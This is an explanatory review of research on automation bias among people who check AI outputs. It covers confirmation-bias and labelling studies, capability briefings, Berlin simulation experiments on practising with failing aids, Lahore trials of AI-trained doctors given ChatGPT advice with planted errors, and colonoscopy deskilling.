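Some older evidence supports teaching people about automation bias itself. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which some participants learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the system. These participants did better than both a control group and people who were only prompted to verify.

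### When the right answer is hard to find

Reviewers often check answers in fields they know little about. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which was right on 75% of the questions. They knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half of them also received a list of points worth researching, generated by GPT-4.

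The list didn't help. People who had it answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without it, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. For example, an answer about contract law might cite a real rule but apply it to the wrong kind of contract. A reviewer who confirms that the rule exists trusts the whole answer more, although she hasn't checked whether the rule applies to this contract. Everyone in the study received the same general warning, so the results can't show whether it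 had any effect, but the warning and 20 minutes of research were not enough to prevent the problem.

A group of ten people answered the same questions without AI and also got 73% right. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. This is weak evidence because the group was so small, but it again raises the possibility that seeing the system's answer first hinders good research.

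In another study by the same researchers, 192 people questioned an older model, GPT-3.5, before choosing an answer. Half first read arguments the model had produced for both possible answers. They were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that giving reviewers the case against an output could help them more than telling them that outputs are sometimes wrong. Many of the people who caught the model's mistakes did so by getting it to contradict itself, which will work less well on more consistent models.

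Mistakes are much harder to catch when spotting them takes knowledge of the subject, and instructions are a poor substitute for that knowledge. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how often people caught different kinds of mistake in the large labelling experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. The 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. They caught 82% of numbers with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of numbers that broke one of the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were on the screen throughout. One correct figure also took specialist knowledge to recognise, and 79% of participants wrongly rejected it.

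Beck and colleagues varied three features of the task:

- In one group the first three AI figures were all wrong, and in another they were all right. This made no meaningful difference to how many errors people caught in the seven tables that followed.
- Some participants could win a bonus for accuracy. This made no meaningful difference either.
- Some had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, which was the extra effort that led people to correct fewer errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for people who only had to mark the figure as wrong).

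People who were sceptical of AI rejected more figures, both correct and wrong, and were still more accurate overall. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which favoured suspicious reviewers. If only 2% had been wrong, the sceptics' false rejections would have lowered their accuracy much more, and the requirement to type in a correction might have seemed like a good idea.

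### What a capability briefing contains

Most of these warnings were a sentence or two long and didn't describe the cases in which the system fails. A capability briefing would be more specific, and researchers who study "onboarding" (introducing users to a particular AI system) have looked at what one might include. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a system's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and limitations as well as the reasons for a particular prediction.

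A later case study by the same group, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, describes how writing such materials changed the developers' understanding of what users needed. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about how to improve onboarding. Interviews can reveal what users want to know, but they can't establish whether knowing it helps them catch errors.

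*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing this. Their software looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in plain words, and users learn the descriptions as rules before they start work. A rule might be to ignore the AI when it counts cars in photographs taken at night. In tests on object recognition and question answering, this training could make people and AI more accurate together.

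Telling reviewers specifically how a system fails doesn't always prevent errors, though. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people learned about a system's limitations and likely sources of error but still followed its wrong advice. The case for detailed briefings is therefore partly practical, because a reviewer who doesn't know where a system fails has little basis for choosing what to check.

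A briefing should start with the system's intended use, meaning the cases its developers built and tested it for. The accuracy figures don't apply to other cases, so a reviewer who knows the intended use can set those aside.

The error rate comes next, stated as errors, such as "40 wrong in every 1,000", instead of "96% accurate". The figure should be as exact as the tests allow. Vicente and Matute rounded their system's 16.7% error rate up to 20% to keep the instructions simple, but they advise organisations to match warnings to actual performance, because an exaggerated warning can make people reject good advice.

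Reviewers would probably benefit more from knowing the error rate for each type of case than from knowing the overall rate. In the tissue experiments, the AI was wrong about 17% of the time, but it was wrong every time on one kind of sample and never on the other five. Students who knew only the overall rate had reason to be slightly suspicious of every label. With the rate for each kind of sample, they would have known which labels to ignore, but no group was given this information.

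The briefing should also list relevant information that the system lacks or can't read, such as the academic title in the hiring experiment, so the reviewer knows what to look up. The reviewer also needs to be told when an update changes any of these points, since what she learned about the old version may be wrong for the new one. A document can't provide practice with real failures, which researchers in Berlin tested, or a signal of likely accuracy beside each case, which doctors in Lahore received in a later trial.

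### A briefing for benefit claims

Imagine that an AI system proposes payments for 1,000 benefit claims. Of these, 900 are ordinary and 2% of the proposals are wrong, which makes 18 errors. The other 100 involve income from abroad and 22% are wrong, which makes 22 errors. The overall error rate is 4%, but 22 of the 40 errors are in a tenth of the claims. The reviewer's briefing could look like this:

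| Part of the briefing | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Proposes monthly payments for new claims from employees. Not for appeals or self-employed people. |
| Errors overall | 40 wrong in 1,000 |
| Errors by type of claim | Ordinary: 18 wrong in 900. Foreign income: 22 wrong in 100. |
| Missing information | The system cannot read foreign payslips. It relies on the amount the claimant entered and may use the wrong currency. |
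| Version | These figures are for version 3. Reviewers will receive new figures before any update goes live. |

Suppose the reviewer has 20 hours for the whole batch and a proper check takes six minutes, so she can check 200 claims. If she picks them at random, they will contain about 8 errors. If she instead checks all 100 claims with foreign income and a random 100 of the ordinary ones, those 200 will contain about 24 errors. If she catches 80% of the errors in the claims she checks, she will find about 6 with the first plan and 19 with the second.

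The reviewer should be quite ready to overrule the system on foreign income, but should want clear evidence before overruling it on an ordinary claim. With the same detection rate, and if each false rejection spoils a correct payment, she improves the results for foreign income as long as she wrongly overturns fewer than about 23% of the correct proposals. For ordinary claims, the limit is about 1.6%.

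Checking some ordinary claims is still worthwhile. They contain 18 of the 40 errors, and about 16 of those would get through under the better plan. The random sample also shows whether the briefing is still accurate. She should expect to find about two errors in 100 ordinary claims. If she found seven, that would be unlikely to be chance, and the office should test the system again. The figure for foreign income is uncertain if it comes from a test on only 100 claims, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. This is a good reason to give reviewers the counts as well as the percentages.

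Extra checks on foreign income could also make claimants who have it wait longer, unless the office starts on their claims sooner. The reviewer should look for payments that are too low as well as too high, because the higher error rate comes from what the system can't read and doesn't suggest that these claimants are less honest.

Suppose that version 4 can read foreign payslips. Errors on foreign income fall to 1 in 100, but a new fault raises the rate on ordinary claims from 2% to 3%. There are now 28 errors in 1,000 claims instead of 40, so the provider can truthfully announce that the system has improved. A reviewer who still has the old briefing would use half of her 200 checks on the 100 foreign-income claims, which now contain one error. She would cover about four errors, whereas 200 checks on ordinary claims would cover six.

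## The Berlin experiments on practising with a failing system

A reviewer can know a system's error rate without having seen it make an error. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments to test what practising with a failing system adds to a warning. They told all participants that an automated aid could fail, but only some participants practised with an aid that occasionally did. The researchers then compared how the two groups coped with a later failure.

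### The spacecraft simulation

Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. Five subsystems kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions in the cabin within set limits. They ran by themselves until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a sensor giving false readings.

An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the cause and listed the steps for dealing with it. Participants who accepted the diagnosis ordered the matching repair and controlled the faulty subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds it took. If the diagnosis was wrong, the repair didn't work. Participants also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so they always had to divide their attention between the aid and other tasks.

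Each gauge stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it, and then showed its reading for ten seconds, so the computer's log recorded what each person had looked at. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compares this record with the checks needed to confirm or refute each diagnosis beyond doubt. A simple fault took two readings and a harder one took three or four. The hardest took two readings and two test adjustments to the system. A participant's score was the share of these checks she completed before ordering a repair. Someone who opened three of four necessary gauges scored 75%, however many other gauges she opened.

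This measures checking better than a count of pages or clicks does. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who knew about past errors opened more pages, but often not the ones that contained the mistakes.

### Practice with wrong diagnoses and with missed alarms

In an experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008, 24 participants learned to use the aid. During training, some encountered a few wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that these could occur. Those who had encountered them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 5 of the 24 participants (21%) made a commission error by following it. Manzey and colleagues report that those who did so had generally tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly. Practising with wrong diagnoses clearly improved checking, but five commission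 errors are too few to show whether it also prevented them.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested practice with missed alarms in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a companion study from the same year. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. Ten faults occurred during training. The aid reported all ten to the warning-only group but failed to report two of them to the practice group. Participants in the practice group had to write down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

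Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Mistake | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Omission error at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Omission error at the next missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Commission error at the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

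The practice group also opened more gauges while no alarm was on, about 19 a minute compared with 14. The extra checks may have helped them notice the missed alarms, but the study doesn't confirm this, because participants who caught the first missed alarm hadn't opened significantly more gauges beforehand than those who overlooked it.

The warning-only group caught up after one missed alarm in the test itself, so practice may not have taught people anything they wouldn't have learned on the job. But on the job they would have learned it from a fault that most of them overlooked. Training helps here because the first failure happens where it can't hurt anybody.

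Practice with missed alarms did not help participants catch the wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of each group followed it, and both groups had opened about 60% of the relevant gauges before accepting earlier diagnoses. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant gauges for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

It isn't clear why 74% of people followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment and only 21% in the other. Part of the reason may be that some participants in the other experiment had practised with wrong diagnoses, while nobody in this one had. The fault in this one may also have been harder to recognise.

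### Practice helps with the kind of failure practised

The reverse also seems to hold. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 conference paper by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but did not make them watch the gauges more while the aid was silent. The researchers hadn't planned this second comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but it fits the companion study. People treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions, and a failure of one didn't make them suspicious of the other.

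Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable in itself. If an aid's alarms are unreliable but its diagnoses are excellent, an operator should watch for missed faults without wasting time checking the diagnoses. But it also means that training has to include failures of every function, as they recommend.

Some software marks risky clauses in contracts and suggests new wording. A lawyer who has practised with bad suggestions will probably read the suggestions more carefully, but she may be no more likely to read the clauses that the software left unmarked. If her employer tests her only on suggestions, she will do well, and the test will not show whether she reads the unmarked clauses.

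The Berlin experiments compared failures of different functions. They were not designed to show whether practice with one kind of wrong diagnosis helps with another, for example whether a lawyer who has seen the software suggest an unenforceable clause will also notice when it gets a date wrong.

### First and second failures

In the larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students used the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair once a participant confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told all participants that the aid was reliable but not perfect and that they should always check it.

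The aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong for half the students, while the others saw no early mistake. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

| Experience with the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
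| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the system fail once appears to have cut later commission errors by about three-quarters. This is the best evidence from Berlin that seeing a wrong diagnosis prevents people from following a later one, but it is fragile. Although the difference is statistically significant (*p* < 0.03), one more error among the students who had seen a failure would have raised *p* to about 0.06.

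The researchers had expected people to become less careful the longer the aid worked well, but the number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students who had not seen the aid fail earlier, those who had seen more correct diagnoses made fewer errors. Each group made so few errors that this could easily be chance, so these results don't show that long experience with a reliable system is harmless.

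Students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their rate of checking stayed high throughout. Over the two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early failure completed 97% of the necessary checks, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. They weren't measurably slower. An employer would therefore learn little about how well reviewers check a system by asking how much they trust it.

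### Looking without seeing

A difference of five percentage points in checking seems too small to explain the fall in errors, and thorough checking did not always prevent them. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped a necessary reading, but the other 5 had opened every gauge they needed.

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student decided, and asked what the readings had been. Four of those five couldn't report them correctly. Three reported a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the gauge had shown a much lower flow. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the readings.

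An earlier experiment in the 2012 paper had suggested the same thing. Of its 56 students, 42 worked with one of three versions of the aid, and none of the 42 had seen it fail. After 18 correct diagnoses it gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 followed it. Eleven of those 18 had made all the necessary checks. They spent no more time on each gauge than usual, whereas people who noticed the mistake slowed down once the readings stopped making sense. Manzey and colleagues think the eleven looked at the gauges without taking in what they saw.

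This is a problem for anyone who uses activity logs as proof of review. A log can show that a claims officer opened the applicant's payslip before approving a payment, but not that she noticed the amount was in a different currency.

In the same experiment, 13 of the 14 students who worked without any aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly, so the aid made people much worse on the fault it got wrong. But students with the aid got nearly 100% of the other faults right, compared with about 91% for students without it. If we assume that everyone who rejected a wrong diagnosis found the right one, the aid would improve results as long as it was wrong less than about 21% of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.43). People did better alone in the tissue experiments of Vicente and Matute because the task was so easy, but here an imperfect aid was worth having even with reviewers who missed many of its errors.

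### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated. After practice, 18% of participants still overlooked the first missed alarm, and two of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis followed another one.

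The results contradict any claim that training makes no difference. Practice with missed alarms cut omission errors at the first miss from 80% to 18%. After one wrong diagnosis, commission errors fell from 20% to 5%. Practice also improved checking of whichever function had failed. Manzey himself co-wrote the later papers, which suggest that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

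Practice didn't reduce the bias when it involved a different kind of failure. People who had practised with missed alarms accepted a wrong diagnosis as readily as people who hadn't. Warnings alone also left much of the bias in place. Every participant was told that the aid could fail, yet in the 2012 paper's experiment with 56 students, up to half of each group still followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. The experiments had no unwarned group, so they don't show how much the warning helped.

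The review also found that "simple practice" can't overcome complacency. This is easier to accept, because hours of practice with a system that is always right could well teach people that checking is pointless. In the Berlin experiments, the practice that helped included system failures.

In the 88-student experiment, the early failure happened at the start of the working session, at most two hours before the final one, and not in a separate course. The experiment shows that having recently seen a failure makes people more careful, but it doesn't show whether a training day in March would have the same effect in June.

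### A training session based on the findings

The benefits office from the previous section could use these results to train its reviewers. Suppose its system proposes payments and flags claims that need a closer look, for example because a document is missing. The plan below combines what the researchers tested with some guesses.

| Part of the session | In the benefits office | Basis |
|---|---|---|
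| Doing the job unaided | The trainee calculates payments for ten claims by hand and has to reach a pass mark | Berlin participants first learned to diagnose faults without the aid, but no experiment tested what happens if they skip this |
| Failures of each function | Of 20 further claims with the system's output, two have a wrong payment and two others should have a flag but don't | The need to cover each function comes from the experiments; the exact numbers are a guess |
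| Feedback | A trainer goes through the errors after every ten claims | Part of the training on missed alarms, but not tested separately |
| Stating the evidence | Before accepting a payment, the trainee writes down the income and currency on the payslip | Inference from the people who looked without seeing |
| Repetition | After any update that changes what the system does, and whenever reviewers start to miss more errors | Inference |

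Two failures of each kind is a compromise. The missed-alarm training used two, the experiment with 88 students used one, and no experiment compared different numbers. A second failure gives trainees who overlook the first another chance. At least one of the wrong payments should be tedious to check, because effort seems to affect whether people check. In the experiment with 56 students, people completed 98% of the necessary checks for simple faults but 91% for the hardest, and those with the most automated aid tended to skip the test adjustments.

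The trainee needs to know that the system fails more often in the session than in normal use. Wrong payments and missing flags affect 4 of the session's 20 claims, or 20%, while the system in the earlier example proposed a wrong payment in 4% of claims. A trainee who expects as many errors in real work may start to overturn correct payments. The 88-student experiment didn't measure false rejections, so it is still unknown whether practice has this side effect.

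Feedback matters more in an office than it did in the simulation, where a participant who ordered the wrong repair soon found out because the alarm stayed red. A reviewer who approves the wrong payment may never find out. Unless a trainer points out the errors she missed, she could finish the session believing that the system had been right every time.

The session is also too short to serve as a test. A reviewer who catches only half of all wrong payments has a one in four chance of catching both wrong payments in the session. To find out how well she reviews, the office would need many more cases with known answers, preferably mixed into her ordinary work.

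The timing of repeats is the weakest part of the plan. Participants in Berlin kept up their checking through two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, but a busy claims officer might see 20 correct proposals early in the morning. The experiments don't justify either a yearly or a monthly refresher. The office could start with a short interval and lengthen it if reviewers' detection rates don't fall between sessions. An update to the system is a clearer reason to repeat the training. If version 4 starts to check applicants' identity documents, practice with wrong payments probably won't make reviewers check that new function.

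### How far the results apply to other reviewers

The participants were mostly male engineering students in their twenties, with no previous experience of the task. They resemble trainee control-room operators more than senior radiologists or judges. Someone with 15 years in a profession has usually seen plenty of colleagues' mistakes and may gain less from a staged failure or resist the lesson, but the experiments can't show which.

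Each person also faced only one or two failures of a given kind in the test. The percentages therefore describe how many people failed at a particular moment, and are a poor estimate of one reviewer's detection rate over hundreds of outputs. Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects develop over months or years at work, while a laboratory experiment has to produce them in a few hours.

The aid was much simpler than most AI systems that people review now. In the version with 88 students, participants had learned to recognise seven possible faults and could check a diagnosis against a few gauges, whose readings always contradicted a wrong one. A language model that summarises a medical history can go wrong in far more ways. It can leave out an allergy, invent a date or describe a suspected illness as confirmed, and the reviewer has no short list of readings that would prove the summary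 right. If practice helps mainly with the kind of failure practised, trainers first have to decide which of these failures count as the same kind.

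## The Lahore trials of doctors trained in AI

The Berlin participants were students learning an unfamiliar task. Three randomised trials led from Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), in Pakistan, instead tested qualified doctors who could consult ChatGPT while diagnosing patients. All the doctors had already taken a course on language models, so the trials resemble the situation of many employers, who must decide how far they can rely on professionals they have trained.

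The course lasted 20 hours in the first two trials. It covered what language models can do, how to word requests to them (prompt engineering) and how to evaluate their answers critically. According to LUMS, doctors also learned to recognise when the AI is wrong.

### Diagnosing with and without ChatGPT

The first trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and later appeared in *Nature Health*, tested whether doctors trained in AI diagnose better with a language model. The researchers recruited 60 doctors, of whom 58 finished. All of them could use conventional resources, and some could also use GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose up to six patients from written descriptions.

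According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), doctors earned points for more than the final diagnosis. They had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that a doctor got 70% of the diagnoses right.

Doctors who used GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

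The training may explain the benefit in Lahore, because an earlier American trial found almost no benefit from giving doctors a language model without special training in using it (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial's median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

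The Pakistani doctors without the model scored far lower than their American counterparts, so the model had more room to improve their scores. A fairer comparison is the share of the model's advantage that doctors gained by using it. In the American trial, the model alone scored 16 points more than doctors without it, and doctors who could use it gained 2 of those points. In Lahore, the model alone scored 39 points more than doctors without it, and doctors who used it gained 27.5 of those points, or roughly 70%. Training may have helped, but doctors may also defer more readily to a model that far outperforms them. Neither trial can separate these two explanations.

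The Lahore doctors could have done worse than the model because they rejected good answers, or because their questions got worse answers than the researchers' questions did. Still, LUMS reports that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed.

### Advice with planted errors

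The second trial tested what doctors do when the model is wrong, which a high score with a mostly reliable model doesn't show. It ran between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could open a recommendation for each case that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

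The results come from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*:

| Measure | No planted errors (22 doctors) | Errors in three of six cases (22 doctors) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

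These averages understate the damage done by the errors, because both groups saw the same advice in three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole gap came from the three flawed cases. The unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in first-choice diagnoses would then be about 29 points on the flawed cases, a fall from roughly 90% to 62%.

Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial written for doctors. If the others were unaffected, the fall among doctors who did read the advice would be about 41 points. These estimates are rough, but they show that an average over good and bad advice can hide a large effect.

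The researchers chose the errors, so the result depends little on how good GPT-4o was and more on how convincing those errors were. Like the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms, the doctors encountered far more errors than they would expect from a system in normal use.

The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none. The first trial can't provide that comparison either. Its doctors, who had ordinary access to GPT-4o, scored 71.4%, slightly lower than the 73.3% scored by doctors whose advice contained planted errors, which suggests that the cases or the way of getting advice differed too much between the trials.

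### What the trial can't say about training

The planted-error trial found that doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. No untrained doctors took part, so the trial can't show what effect the training had.

To find out how much training protects doctors from a model's errors, researchers would have to give the same cases to untrained doctors, with and without planted errors. If the errors lowered untrained doctors' scores by 25 points, training would have prevented 11 points of that loss. If they lowered scores by 14 points, as they did for trained doctors, training would have given no protection. Untrained doctors could even lose fewer than 14 points, because a course that teaches people to get good answers from a model may also make them more willing to consult and believe it.

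Training 100 doctors for 20 hours each takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of one doctor's full-time work. The benefit in the first trial might justify that time, but employers don't yet have evidence that the course protects patients from the model's mistakes.

Shorter teaching has had discouraging results too. In the pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before doing an exercise with a chatbot, but they still didn't reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence. They had much less medical knowledge than the Lahore doctors, so this is weak evidence of how well the same lecture would work for a hospital's staff.

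### A rating beside each recommendation

The third trial tested a separate signal beside each AI recommendation, instead of a general warning before work starts. Qazi, Ali and colleagues described it in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. The 72 doctors, who had taken AI training, assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors.

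One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a coloured light beside each recommendation. The percentage and light were based on the average of ratings by three language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The registered plan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, bases the light's colour on the average of three models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also given the recommendation.

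The coloured light gives the doctor a second opinion as she makes her decision. She doesn't have to remember where ChatGPT tends to fail, because the light directs her attention to the recommendations that most need checking. Both groups had taken a course, so the light's benefit came on top of training.

The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the interval runs from barely noticeable to substantial. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The ratings probably mattered more, because the accuracy figure was the same for every case. Some of the gain may also have come from cases where the recommendation was correct, if a reassuring colour stopped some doctors from rejecting it.

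### When the models share an error

A second opinion is useful only if it comes from someone who doesn't make the same mistakes. Suppose that ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and that it recommends the wrong diagnosis. The colour then depends on how many of the rating models recognise the mistake, and how strongly they object:

| What happens | GPT-5.1 | Claude | Gemini | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
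| Both other models doubt the diagnosis | 95% | 40% | 45% | 60% | Red |
| Claude shares the error, Gemini doubts it | 95% | 95% | 40% | 77% | Red |
| Claude shares the error, Gemini is unsure | 95% | 95% | 60% | 83% | Orange |
| All three share the error | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Green |

If two models are 95% confident in a wrong diagnosis, the third has to be less than 50% confident to turn the light red. Averaging hides milder doubt. Showing the doctor the lowest of the three ratings, or a note that the models disagree, would reveal that doubt but would also cause more false alarms.

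A shared error can leave the doctor worse off than having no light, because she may check less when the light isn't red. In an invented example, the system makes 100 wrong recommendations, and the doctor catches half of them without the light. With it, she catches 80% of those marked red but only 30% of the rest. If the models mark 70 of the 100 red, she catches 65 errors. If they mark 40 red, she catches 50, the same as without the light, and if they mark 20 red, she catches only 40. The example leaves out correct recommendations that she rejects because of a red light, but it shows why a hospital needs to know how many of the system's real errors the light flags.

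The trial probably tested the light under favourable conditions. The researchers deliberately put the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes, and whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis could easily lead it to approve that diagnosis. Using another company's model for the rating would help somewhat, but that model would have learned from much of the same text and may have picked up the same outdated guideline or tendency to overlook a rare disease.

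All the models are also given the same description of the patient. If it doesn't mention that she has just returned from a region with malaria, they may all diagnose flu with high confidence, but the doctor can ask about her travels. In the first trial, doctors did better than the AI in cases where it seemed to miss warning signs and the patient's circumstances. If other models miss the same things, the light will mislead doctors most in the cases where their own judgement is most valuable.

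A hospital could reduce this risk by testing the light on past cases with a known diagnosis and telling doctors how often each colour's recommendations were wrong. A line such as "Of 500 green recommendations, 15 were wrong" would be useful in a capability briefing, and would also remind doctors to examine the patient even when the light is green.

### Unaided skill after routine AI use

Each Lahore trial measured doctors' performance at only one point in time, so the trials don't show how long any benefit of the course lasts. The medical knowledge that doctors use to check AI may also fade if AI does part of their work every day.

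The best-known evidence is the Polish study *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 endoscopists found adenomas less often without AI after AI support became routine. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and the doctors looked for them by examining the bowel with a camera. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others as part of a larger trial.

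The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for almost 28 years on average.

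They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier patients (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648), a fall of about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for the reason for each examination because they didn't know it for more than a third of patients. Sánchez adds that the two periods fell in different seasons. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter, such as a heavier workload, could have contributed.

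It isn't clear how much harm the fall would have done. The doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before and 0.063 after. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The growths they missed may therefore have been mostly less advanced, though the study was too small to settle this.

Even if the fall is real, critics disagree about what it means. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter of the same title, distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which doctors practise part of a task less because a tool reliably does it, and pay more attention to other parts, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They think this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Levartovsky and Kopylov, writing in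 the same issue, are more worried. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI, and suspect that doctors wait for the software's markings instead of searching.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses that need testing in proper trials. They also raise a problem with the evidence in favour of AI. Randomised trials found that AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 points compared with doctors working unaided. If frequent use of AI has made those doctors worse at unaided work, part of the apparent benefit comes from a weaker comparison group. If their unaided detection fell as much as the Polish doctors' did, a gain of 8.1 points would be only about 2 points over their original standard.

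There is also evidence against skill loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the results of AI-assisted colonoscopy as a sign that doctors learn from the software. Sánchez's review found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study. It seems reasonable to treat the loss as a real possibility that hospitals should check for, but not as an established effect of AI.

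### Practice without the AI

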